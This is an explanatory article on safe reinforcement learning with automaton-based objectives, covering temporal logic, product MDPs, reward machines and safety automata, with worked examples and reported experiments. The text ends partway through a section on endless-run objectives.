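# Safe reinforcement learning with automaton-based objectives and failure states

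## What does an automaton add to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it settles on behaviour that earns more reward. Designers usually specify the task by writing a reward function by hand. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and moves from state to state by fixed rules. Researchers combine the two when a task depends on what has already happened, as in "visit the depot before the customer". The automaton reads a record of the run as it unfolds, and its state determines which steps earn reward, which steps break a rule and when the run has failed.

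Some of the reasons for using an automaton are practical. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, describe hand-written reward functions as tedious to write and error-prone. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add that an engineer can check a finished policy against a logical specification separately from training, and that a learning algorithm given the specification from the start can exploit its structure. A stronger, mathematical reason is that some very simple tasks have no adequate reward function of the ordinary kind.

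### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A run is an infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions.

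A policy determines how the agent acts. The most general kind maps the whole history to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Finite-memory policies are between the two. They store one of finitely many memory values and update it at each step.

An ordinary reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, and there are two common ways to combine the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of an endless run. The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so early steps dominate. The limit-average reward is the average of the first t rewards as t grows without bound (formally, the lower limit of its expected value). The rewards from any finite number of early steps don't affect this average, so a million on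 the first step followed by zeros forever averages to zero. Kazemi and colleagues argue that averages suit tasks with no natural end, because a discount factor close enough to 1 to approximate long-run behaviour makes learning slow and unstable. Under both criteria, every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless, which is important for what follows.

If an engineer knows P, linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time. A reinforcement learner does not know P. In the setting of Alur and colleagues, it knows S, A and s₀, and it can use a simulator with two functions: "reset" returns the environment to s₀, and "step" takes an action and samples the next state. A real robot can serve as the simulator. Because P is unknown when the rewards are written, a translation from task to rewards has to be correct for every possible P. The translation is optimality-preserving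 if, whatever the transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of completing the task.

### Rules about whole runs

An automaton reads labels rather than raw states. Labels are basic facts, such as "goal" or "hazard", that a labelling function supplies. Many authors attach labels to states, as *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from specifications, does. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) attaches them to transitions, which also allows rules about actions, such as reaching a state without ever taking action a.

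Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what a sequence of labels should look like. Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic into computer science as a way to reason about programs. LTL takes the basic facts, the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds operators for time. The two basic ones are X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Two more are abbreviations: F φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ ("always φ") means that φ holds now and at every later step. Four formulas cover much of what people ask of a learning agent:

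| Formula | What it requires | What a finite stretch of the run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | The agent reaches the goal at some point | Success, never failure |
| G ¬hazard | The agent never meets the hazard | Failure, never success |
| ¬hazard U goal | The agent reaches the goal and meets no hazard before that | Success or failure |
| G F checkpoint | The agent visits the checkpoint again and again, for ever | Neither |

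The last formula nests two operators and means that, at every moment, the agent will visit the checkpoint again later. The third formula is easy to misuse because it doesn't restrict what happens after the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can then drive into the hazard without violating the formula. F goal ∧ G ¬hazard requires the agent to reach the goal and to avoid the hazard at all times.

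The right-hand column of the table informally shows the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning of the run that no continuation can repair. For G ¬hazard, the bad prefix ends at the first hazard. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. F goal is a liveness property because an agent that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the goal. G F checkpoint is another. Many useful rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property is the intersection of one of each. For instance, ¬hazard U goal splits into "no hazard before the goal, whether or not the goal ever comes" and "the goal comes eventually".

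The value of a policy under such a specification is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, and an optimal policy maximises that probability. This probability differs from a discounted reward, even for F goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that a first arrival at step k is then worth γᵏ. The formula counts early and late arrivals equally. Suppose also that a short route takes 2 steps and succeeds nine times in ten, while a long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the short route has an expected discounted reward of about 0.88 and the long one about 0.82, so the discounted learner picks the route that sometimes fails. Raising γ to 0.999 reverses the order (0.90 against 0.98), but how high γ must be depends on the transition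 probabilities, which the learner does not know. Alur and colleagues proved that no optimality-preserving translation from reachability to discounted reward exists.

### A task that no transition reward captures

Limit-average reward avoids that problem because it does not penalise lateness, but it has another weakness, which Le and colleagues show with a two-state environment. A car is either on the road (s₀) or at a petrol station (s₁). On the road, action a keeps the car there and action b takes it to the station. At the station, the only action is b, which leads back to the road. All transitions are deterministic. Only the transition from road to station has a label, p.

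The task is to visit the station exactly once, to save time or fuel. In LTL this is (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p means that the agent is at the station. The formula requires the agent to visit the station eventually and, from the next step onwards, never to visit it again. It combines a safety requirement, at most one visit, with a liveness requirement, at least one visit.

According to Proposition 4 in the paper, no reward function R(s, a, s′) can express this task through its limit average. A reward function expresses the task only if every policy with the highest limit average succeeds with the highest possible probability, which here is 1. The proof compares two runs, where x is the reward for staying on the road, y for driving to the station and z for driving back.

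A successful car stays on the road for some number of steps, makes one round trip, and stays on the road for good. After t steps, once the trip lies behind it, the car has collected (t − 2)x + y + z. Its average is

x + (y + z − 2x)/t,

and the second term shrinks to nothing as t grows, so the limit-average reward is x. The other car never leaves the road. It earns x at every step and its average is also x. One car satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, yet their rewards are equal. Now suppose that R did express the task. Its optimal policies would all succeed, so they would all average x. But then the car that never visits the station ties with them, which makes it optimal too, and it fails. No such R exists.

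Trying specific rewards illustrates the proof. If the car receives a reward of a million for driving to the station and zero for everything else, the best policy is to shuttle back and forth forever, which averages half a million per step but breaks the rule at the second visit. If the reward is lowered until shuttling averages less than staying on the road, the best available average is x, which the car can attain by visiting the station once or never. If the two averages are equal, every policy is optimal. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, since they are all 1 in this environment.

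Discounting does not make an ordinary reward function sufficient here, even though a single visit does change a discounted total. Under both criteria, some memoryless policy is always optimal. A memoryless policy in this environment chooses b on the road with some fixed probability. If that probability is zero, the car never visits the station. If it is above zero, the car visits the station infinitely often over an endless run, with probability 1. Every memoryless policy therefore fails at the task, so any reward function on these two states has at least one optimal policy that fails. A reward that depends only on the current transition does not distinguish the first arrival on the road from the return from the station, so if the first trip is worthwhile, the next one is too.

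Rewards can also fail when the task is to produce a label c again and again, so that no finite beginning matters. Le and colleagues construct an example in an appendix, which can be shown with illustrative numbers. From the start, action a leads with probability 0.99 to a state that yields c at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.99, and otherwise sends it on a short detour that yields c once. Always choosing b succeeds with certainty, because the detours keep recurring, while choosing a succeeds with probability 0.99. But if each c earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.99 for a and about 0.01 for b. The average measures how often c occurs, whereas the specification requires only that c keep occurring. Changing the reward values does not fix this, because Le and colleagues prove that every reward function on transitions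 fails for some choice of the probabilities. Adding memory of past labels is not enough either, since Alur and colleagues proved that even a limit-average reward with finite memory fails on such tasks if it can access only the labels.

Both examples are part of a wider literature on what rewards can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines three ways of stating a task and finds, for each, tasks that no ordinary reward function can capture. It also gives efficient procedures for constructing such a function whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies the same question for tasks with several objectives or with risk aversion. The petrol station example differs from others in this literature mainly in needing only a small fix.

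### The automaton and the product

The car has no record of how many visits it has made. An automaton for the task can keep this record with only three states: q₀ for no visits, q₁ for one, and q₂ for more than one. The automaton starts in q₀. The label p moves it from q₀ to q₁ and from q₁ to q₂, where it stays. Steps without a label leave its state unchanged.

A deterministic automaton has a finite set of states Q, an initial state and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each state and set of labels. Because runs never end, acceptance cannot be decided at the last symbol and must depend on what happens infinitely often. Le and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, whose condition is a list of pairs of state sets (A, R). A run passes if, for at least one pair, it visits A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular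 objectives, which include everything LTL can express. The petrol task needs a single pair, with A = {q₁} and R empty. A run cannot return to q₁ after leaving it, so it visits q₁ infinitely often exactly when it enters q₁ and stays there.

The next step is to run the environment and the automaton side by side. The result is the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q). When the agent takes action a in the pair (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s, a, s′), and the automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, λ(s, a, s′)), where λ is the labelling function. Two environment states and three automaton states give six pairs, of which the car can reach five:

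| Current pair | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| (s₀, q₀): on the road, no visit yet | (s₀, q₀) | (s₁, q₁) |
| (s₁, q₁): at the station, first visit | not available | (s₀, q₁) |
| (s₀, q₁): on the road, one visit made | (s₀, q₁) | (s₁, q₂) |
| (s₁, q₂): at the station, a visit too many | not available | (s₀, q₂) |
| (s₀, q₂): on the road, more than one visit made | (s₀, q₂) | (s₁, q₂) |

The road now appears three times, once for each thing the car might need to remember, and a memoryless policy on the pairs solves the task by taking b in (s₀, q₀), b in (s₁, q₁) and a in (s₀, q₁). In the original environment, this is a finite-memory policy under which the car drives to the station once and then stays on the road. Rewards can now distinguish success from failure as well. If every step that starts in q₁ has reward 1 and every other step has reward 0, the successful car averages 1, while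 the car that never visits the station and the car that shuttles back and forth both average 0. A reward that uses a finite memory in this way is called a reward machine.

The agent needs no further memory. Whenever two histories end in the same pair (s, q), the environment behaves the same way after both, because its probabilities depend only on s and the next action. The automaton also accepts the same continuations, because its moves depend only on q and the labels to come. Nothing else in the past can change the probability of success, so the agent loses nothing by choosing its action from the pair alone. Kazemi and colleagues state the corresponding result for omega-regular objectives, that optimal policies can be memoryless on the product and that each such policy gives a finite-memory policy in the original MDP.

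This holds when satisfying the specification is the only aim, but the same paper shows that it can fail when there is a second aim. In its example, an agent must visit a state labelled a infinitely often, but it earns an outside reward of 1 per step only while it stays in another state. If the agent repeatedly stays away from a for k steps and then visits it, its average outside reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for k = 98 and increases with k. To reach an average of exactly 1, the agent must lengthen its stays without limit, which is impossible with finite memory. A finite-memory policy can still get arbitrarily close to 1.

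A learner can use the product without knowing P. It calls "step" in the original simulator, looks up the label of the resulting transition and uses it to advance the automaton. Alur and colleagues treat this construction as the basic example of a conversion that needs no transition probabilities. The state space grows to as many as |S| × |Q| pairs, and the construction requires that the agent fully observe the environment's state and that the labels be correct.

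The product also reduces a question about infinite runs to one about reaching certain pairs, by a standard argument that Palasamudram and colleagues set out. From some pairs in the product, a suitable policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. The set of such pairs depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification is then the highest achievable probability of reaching one of these pairs. For the car, (s₀, q₀), (s₁, q₁) and (s₀, q₁) all qualify, and the two pairs with q₂ do not.

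Learning to reach a target is still hard when the probabilities are unknown. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that after a number of samples that can be bounded in advance, the policy is very likely close to optimal. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety or reachability. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster at each step. Repeating the second action forever leads to disaster with probability 1, yet a million trials will almost certainly show no difference between the two. For any fixed number of trials, there is a risk small enough to stay hidden.

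Optimality in the limit is still possible, and Le and colleagues proved this for all omega-regular objectives. Palasamudram and colleagues achieve it for reachability by guessing the smallest transition probability in stages (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) while tightening the permitted error at the same rate. With probability 1, every policy from some stage onwards is exactly optimal, but the learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage. Both methods estimate the transition probabilities as they learn. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives the first method with a limit guarantee for reachability that does not estimate them, which cuts storage from the order of |S|²|A| numbers to |S||A|. The guarantee covers only environments in which the agent cannot postpone the end of a run for ever. The car can do this by staying in (s₀, q₀), so the method would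 apply only after someone had merged such regions into single states, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

### Breaking the specification and leaving a plan

The word "failure" has two meanings in work on these methods, and they are easy to confuse in the petrol station example. When the car arrives at the station a second time, it breaks the specification, and nothing it does later can repair the run. The automaton enters q₂, which is called a violation state, and the run so far is called a bad prefix. Only the safety part of a specification can fail in this way. A car that stays on the road for ever also fails the task, but the automaton stays in q₀ and the failure does not happen at any particular step.

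In the other sense, failure means departing from a plan. To make sure that an agent eventually satisfies an endless objective, Le and colleagues reward it for following one particular plan that is certain to succeed. Their reward machine has a deviation state, written ⊥, for an agent that has left the plan. For the car, the two kinds of failure coincide, because after its single visit the plan is to take *a* forever, and the first *b* both leaves the plan and breaks the rule.

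Another two-state example from the same paper shows that an agent can deviate from a plan without violating the specification. In s₀, action b keeps the agent in s₀ and action a leads to s₁. From s₁, action a leads back to s₀. The task is to visit s₁ infinitely often, and the natural plan is to take a at every step. An agent that takes b once deviates from this plan, but it can return to a on the next step and still visit s₁ infinitely often. In fact, no finite sequence of actions can violate this specification. The reward machine still withholds reward after a deviation, because an agent that took b at every step would remain in the same promising part of the environment and never visit s₁ again.

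## How does a reward machine encode a task and its safety rules?

In the petrol station example, the automaton supplied the memory, and a separate rule attached rewards to its states. A reward machine combines the two in a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run, updates its state and outputs a reward at every step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner.

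### The parts of the machine

The same group refined the definition in a longer paper, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). In that version a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of states U
- an initial state u₀ in U
- a set of terminal states F, which end the run (F is empty for a task that never ends)
- an update function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state for each current state and set of labels
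- a reward function δᵣ, which gives the reward

Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent's action a moves the environment from s to s′. The labelling function supplies the labels σ = L(s, a, s′). The agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ). In this "simple" form, the reward depends only on the machine state and the labels. In the general form, each machine state has a reward function R(s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. The 2018 version had no terminal states and attached the reward functions to the machine's transitions, but it could express the same rewards.

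A reward machine with one state is an ordinary reward function. With more states, the machine can reward the same step in the environment differently depending on what happened before. It can only distinguish histories that a finite automaton can tell apart, so it cannot keep an unlimited count.

### A robot that carries medicine

A hospital robot must fetch medicine from the pharmacy and deliver it to the ward, and it must never enter a wet corridor while carrying the medicine. It starts in the lobby, which is next to the ward. A wet corridor one square long and a dry corridor two squares long both connect the lobby to the pharmacy. The robot picks up the medicine automatically when it enters the pharmacy (label m) and hands it over when it enters the ward (label d). Entering the wet corridor produces the label w.

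The environment's state is only the robot's position, which does not show whether the robot is carrying anything. The machine has to remember that. Each cell below gives the next machine state and the reward:

| Machine state | No label | m (pharmacy) | w (wet corridor) | d (ward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: empty-handed | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁: carrying medicine | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | v, 0 | u₂, 1 |
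| u₂: delivered | run ends | run ends | run ends | run ends |
| v: violation | v, 0 | v, 0 | v, 0 | v, 0 |

Two runs show the machine at work. In both, the robot takes the wet corridor on the way out, which the rule allows.

| Step | Successful run | State, reward | Failed run | State, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet corridor (w) | u₀, 0 | Wet corridor (w) | u₀, 0 |
| 2 | Pharmacy (m) | u₁, 0 | Pharmacy (m) | u₁, 0 |
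| 3 | Dry corridor | u₁, 0 | Wet corridor (w) | v, 0 |
| 4 | Dry corridor | u₁, 0 | Lobby | v, 0 |
| 5 | Lobby | u₁, 0 | Ward (d) | v, 0 |
| 6 | Ward (d) | u₂, 1 | | |

Entering the wet corridor is harmless at step 1 but breaks the rule at step 3. The failed robot still reaches the ward, one step earlier than the successful robot, but it earns no reward there because the machine never leaves v. With a discount factor of 0.9, the successful run is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the machine had no violation state and stayed in u₁ when it read w, the shortcut would be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the robot would learn to take it.

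The medicine example is a variant of one in the original papers, where an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. In the 2018 version, breaking a decoration sent the machine to a state that gave no further reward, while in the 2020 version it ended the run. The 2018 machine also rewarded any arrival at the office with coffee, even if the agent broke a decoration on the same step, while the 2020 machine gave the reward only if no decoration broke. This difference had no effect on a map where no square was both an office and a decoration. In the medicine example, a wet patch in the ward's doorway would produce w and d together, and the designer would have to decide which label takes priority.

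In the table, a violation also earns zero reward, the same as waiting in the lobby for ever. A designer who considers a violation worse than a missed delivery has to add a penalty, and choosing its size is a separate problem.

### From a safety rule to a state to avoid

A general construction can supply the violation state, so it need not come from a designer's intuition. A safety property is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its bad prefixes, which are the finite beginnings of runs that violate the property however they continue. The automaton therefore accepts a run when the run has violated the property. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use this construction in *RECREG*, a method for enforcing regular safety properties during learning, and note that it covers every safety property that LTL can express.

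The automaton for the medicine rule alone needs three states: empty-handed, carrying and violation. The label m leads from empty-handed to carrying, d leads back, and w leads from carrying to violation. Unlike the reward machine above, this automaton continues after a delivery, so it also covers every later trip.

Once the automaton enters the violation state, it can never leave, because every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad. In the product MDP, the rule therefore becomes "never reach a pair that contains the violation state", and

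probability of obeying the rule = 1 − probability of ever reaching a violation pair.

This standard is demanding because "ever" covers all of the robot's trips. If the robot has a 1% risk of skidding into the wet corridor on each trip with medicine, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a violation.

To train a policy that is as safe as possible, Goodall and Belardinelli assign a cost of 1 to every step that ends in a violation pair and 0 to all other steps. Ordinary discounting would give later violations a smaller total cost, so they use eventual discounting, which starts to discount only after the violation. Every run that breaks the rule then has a total cost of exactly 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with γ = 0.9, whether the violation comes at step 3 or step 3,000. Minimising the expected cost is thus the same as minimising the probability of a violation.

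Experiments with the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, show how large safety automata can get. One rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never to run out of oxygen and never to take a hit, and its automaton has 5 states. Another requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton has 31 states because it has to count the steps. The deadline makes this rule a safety property, since every violation has a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps after which the rule is broken whatever happens next. A rule that only required the submarine to surface eventually would have no bad prefix, because it could always surface later, so a safety automaton could not detect a violation.

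A pair can be unsafe even if it does not include the violation state. If the door to the dry corridor locks behind the robot while it is in the pharmacy, its only way out is through the wet corridor. The robot has not broken the rule, but it can no longer deliver the medicine without doing so. If it also cannot stay where it is, it is in an irrecoverable state, from which every course of action leads to a violation. Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on how the environment behaves, so it cannot be determined from the automaton alone.

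### One observed transition, many updates

Because the learner has access to the whole machine, it can get more from each step than the reward it actually received. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a when the environment is in s and the machine is in u. After a step with reward r that leads to (s′, u′), it moves the estimate part of the way towards

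r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the run ends at that step, the target is just r.

Plain Q-learning on the product makes one update per step. Because the step's labels, δᵤ and δᵣ are all known, the learner can also calculate what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these results counterfactual experiences. With them, the learner makes one update for each machine state in U, using the same s, a and s′ every time.

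Suppose the robot walks from the lobby into the ward before it has found the pharmacy. The step earns no reward in u₀, but in u₁ it would have earned 1 and completed the task. The learner therefore records that going from the lobby to the ward is worth 1 when the robot has the medicine. By the time the robot finds the pharmacy, it has already learned the last part of the route.

The same calculation applies to violations. When the empty-handed robot walks from the lobby into the wet corridor, it breaks no rule. The update for u₁ still leads to v, so the learner discovers that this step would break the rule in u₁. But the robot always has medicine when it leaves the pharmacy, so it never makes a harmless trip from there into the wet corridor. A learner that stores a separate estimate for every pair therefore has to break the rule at least once to find out where that exit leads.

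With Q-learning in a finite environment, counterfactual updates still converge to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair of environment and machine states infinitely often. The proof assumes that the machine's state has no effect on how the environment moves. The next position then has the same probabilities whichever machine state the learner imagines, so every counterfactual experience is a fair sample. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study a case where this assumption fails. In their simulated treatment task, a patient's symptoms tend to worsen until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and after that they tend to improve. The automaton tracks which dynamics apply, so a transition can update only the automaton states that share the dynamics under which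 it occurred. The medicine robot would have the same problem if the load made it more likely to skid and the environment's state did not include the load.

### The original experiments and what followed

The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), kept a separate set of estimates for each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared it with plain Q-learning on the product and with hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for each subgoal. They used three test environments:

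- an office grid with 4 tasks and 30 trials
- a grid based on the game Minecraft, with 10 crafting tasks, 10 random maps and 3 trials per map
- a "water world" of moving coloured balls, with 10 tasks and 10 random maps, where neural networks replaced the tables of estimates

In the office environment, QRM soon solved all four tasks optimally, while plain Q-learning had not done so by the end of training. The hierarchical methods learned quickly but settled on worse routes. For example, a "get coffee" skill takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. QRM also did best in the other two environments, although it is not guaranteed to converge when used with neural networks.

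The 2020 paper replaced the separate sets of estimates with a single one that takes the machine state as an input, a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). The two approaches are identical when the estimates are stored in tables. Toro Icarte and colleagues reran the office tasks with 60 trials and added a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. When the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, it completed about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with a hierarchical method, averaged over 20 runs. The standard algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

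The counterfactual method's advantage depends on the task. When HalfCheetah had to pass a series of points and earned a reward only at the last one, the hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while the counterfactual method needed 120 in its better runs and was unreliable. Imagining other machine states did not make the reward easier to find, because the agent still had to reach the last point to earn it. The extra updates also raised the average running time from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds on a single office task, and from 1.3 to 49 minutes on the ten crafting tasks together.

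The same paper used the machine to generate intermediate rewards, but the method gives a positive reward for breaking the safety rule. It treats the machine as a small MDP and calculates the value of each state. For the medicine machine with γ = 0.9, the values are 0.9 for u₀, 1 for u₁ and 0 for v. The method then adds a shaping reward to each step, equal to the value of the old state minus γ times the value of the new one. A robot that idles with the medicine gets 0.1 per step, but a robot that takes it into the wet corridor gets 1 at once. The best policy does not change, because idling forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as the violation, and delivery is worth 2. However, until the robot makes its first delivery, the largest reward it receives comes from breaking the rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted this problem in the case of broken decorations. They could not remove it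 by giving good and bad terminal states different values, because the theory behind shaping requires all terminal states to have the same value.

*About Time* (2025) later added clocks to reward machines so that tasks could include timing constraints. Its counterfactual experiences vary the clock readings and the delays between actions instead of the machine state. With these experiences, Q-learning achieved higher returns and shorter episodes in a taxi task and a frozen-lake task. Other researchers have learned reward machines from experience, which raises the question of what happens when the labels are wrong.

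### One machine or two?

The medicine machine contains both the task and the safety rule. A designer could instead leave the task reward unchanged and run a second automaton alongside it for the rule. The choice changes what the robot should do after a violation. In the single machine, v cancels the reward for delivery, so the robot has no reason to continue. With a separate automaton, the robot is penalized for entering the wet corridor but still receives a reward of 1 at the ward. The single machine is right if water ruins the medicine, and the separate automaton is right if the water is only a nuisance. Separate automata are also easier to change. A combined machine may need a state for every pairing of task progress and rule status, and the designer has to rebuild it when a rule changes.

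Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed the second design in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They use the constrained MDP, a standard model in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Three functions determine the cost. The first translates each transition into a symbol, the second uses that symbol to advance the automaton, and the third assigns a cost to the automaton's new state. The learner also receives the automaton state as an extra input. Without it, the robot would receive a cost of 1 on some visits to the wet corridor and 0 on others, for no reason it could observe.

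These automata need not have a permanent violation state. One rule that Quint and colleagues tested forbids "dithering", such as moving left, right, left and right in succession. After a violation, the automaton can return to its start state and detect the next one, so the total cost counts violations. This suits rules that an agent may break occasionally, but it is a poor fit for rules the agent must never break, because the limit applies only to the average across runs. A policy that commits no violations in nine runs and 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25.

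An agent that receives a cost only when it violates a rule gets little warning. Quint and colleagues therefore also tested a denser cost, based on how many steps usually pass between each automaton state and the next violation. Moving to a more dangerous state adds a small cost, and moving back subtracts cost. For the medicine robot, picking up the medicine would add a cost, and delivering it would subtract most of that amount.

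Their cleanest test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The same learning algorithm, with the same adjustable penalty, trained with and without the automaton state as an input in 12 environments. The results below are fractions of what an unconstrained agent scored, with the automaton state first in each cell:

| Environment | Return (with / without) | Violations at the end of training | Violations over all of training |
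|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Push1 | 0.549 / 0.692 | 0.042 / 0.496 | 0.061 / 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 / 0.670 | 0.173 / 0.295 | 0.148 / 0.258 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.086 / 0.115 | 0.124 / 0.202 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.147 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 |

Violations over the whole of training fell in 11 of the 12 environments. Quint and colleagues report that the automaton version was at least as good on both return and cost, and better on one, in 6 of the 12. That count is based on costs over all of training, and it drops to 4 when based on violations at the end of training. In three environments, including Car-Button2, the agent with the automaton state earned about 3% or less of the unconstrained return, so it had few violations but made almost no progress on the task. The experiment also provides little evidence about memory, because the Safety Gym rule forbids contact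 with hazards and the automaton state reflects the distance to the nearest one, which the robot's sensors already measure. The benefit probably came from presenting that information in a more useful form.

The experiments in three Atari games compared agents penalized for violations with an agent that had no penalty, so they mainly show that penalties work. With the settings that gave the fewest violations, the rate of moving in one direction four times in a row fell from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps in Breakout, and the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, the same rate fell from 9.7 to 2.7. The average score also fell, from 2,250 to 1,859, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. The "danger zone" rule in Space Invaders, which required the ship to keep its distance from enemy bullets, did not test the penalties, because the agent without them never broke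 it either.

The experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, separate the effect of the penalty from that of adding the automaton state as an input. HalfCheetah made 83 dithering movements per episode with neither, and 81 with the automaton state but no penalty. A moderate penalty reduced this to 62 and raised the reward from 1,555 to 2,524, perhaps because dithering also makes it run worse. The largest penalty reduced dithering to 17 movements, but the reward fell to 639. Quint and colleagues also tried blocking any action that would lead to a violation, instead of penalizing the violation.

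Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) combine elements of both designs in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. Their safety automaton, called a safeguard, is separate from the task, but they use its output to compute a single reward. A penalty replaces the task reward on any step that ends in a state from which the automaton can no longer accept. They state a theorem that any penalty below the task reward yields the safest policy, but they treat the task reward as constant in the proof.

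Their main contribution is to train the agent with a series of safeguards. In a grid based on Minecraft, the agent begins with two rules, never to touch lava and never to meet a monster called a creeper. Later safeguards allow lava once the agent has taken wood to a workbench, and the creeper once it has also collected iron and visited a smithing table. When the agent first reaches a safeguard state, the value estimates for that state start from those of the states that lead to it, so the agent keeps the caution it learned in the previous stage.

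Over 10 runs in this grid, the series earned a return close to an unconstrained learner's, with far fewer violations. An agent that had only the final safeguard from the start earned less and broke the rules more often than the series, even though it trained on the same final rules, so the order of training mattered as well as the automaton. The pattern was similar over 10 runs in ViZDoom, a first-person shooter that the agent sees only as video frames. There, the agent had to collect a shield before crossing lava, and both a shield and a weapon before facing an enemy.

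Omi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to recognise insecure network code. Training on the series again succeeded, while training on the final rules alone earned no meaningful reward. This is weaker evidence for safety automata because the safeguards were written instructions to a second language model that graded the answers, and the reward measured whether GPT-2 classified the code correctly.

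## How are objectives over endless runs turned into rewards?

The medicine robot's task ended when it reached the ward, but other tasks have no last step. A robot may have to restock the ward again and again, or find a charging bay and then stay there for good. Success depends on what the robot keeps doing as the run continues, so no single moment completes the task and a designer cannot attach a reward to its completion.

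### What must recur and what must stop

A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting transitions and accepts every run that takes at least one of them infinitely often. Some definitions use accepting states instead. For G F restock, the accepting transitions are those that read the label "restock". The Rabin condition from the petrol station example can also require that something eventually stops, because each pair (A, R) allows only finitely many visits to R. A Büchi condition is a Rabin condition with one pair and an empty R.

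The difference matters for F G bay, which requires the robot to be in the bay at every step from some point on. A single Rabin pair expresses this, with steps in the bay as A and steps outside it as R. No deterministic Büchi automaton can, because it would have to take an accepting transition during every long enough stay in the bay. If the robot kept leaving and coming back, the automaton would take infinitely many accepting transitions and wrongly accept the run. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid this problem by guessing, here that the robot will stay in the bay from now on, and they can express every omega-regular objective.

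### Where an endless run settles

An end component is a set of states, with a choice of allowed actions in each, where no allowed action can lead outside the set and allowed actions can take the agent from any state in the set to any other. The product for the petrol station has five end components. The car can stay on the road before its first visit or after exactly one visit. After a second visit, it can stay on the road, shuttle back and forth, or mix the two. Only staying on the road after exactly one visit satisfies the task.

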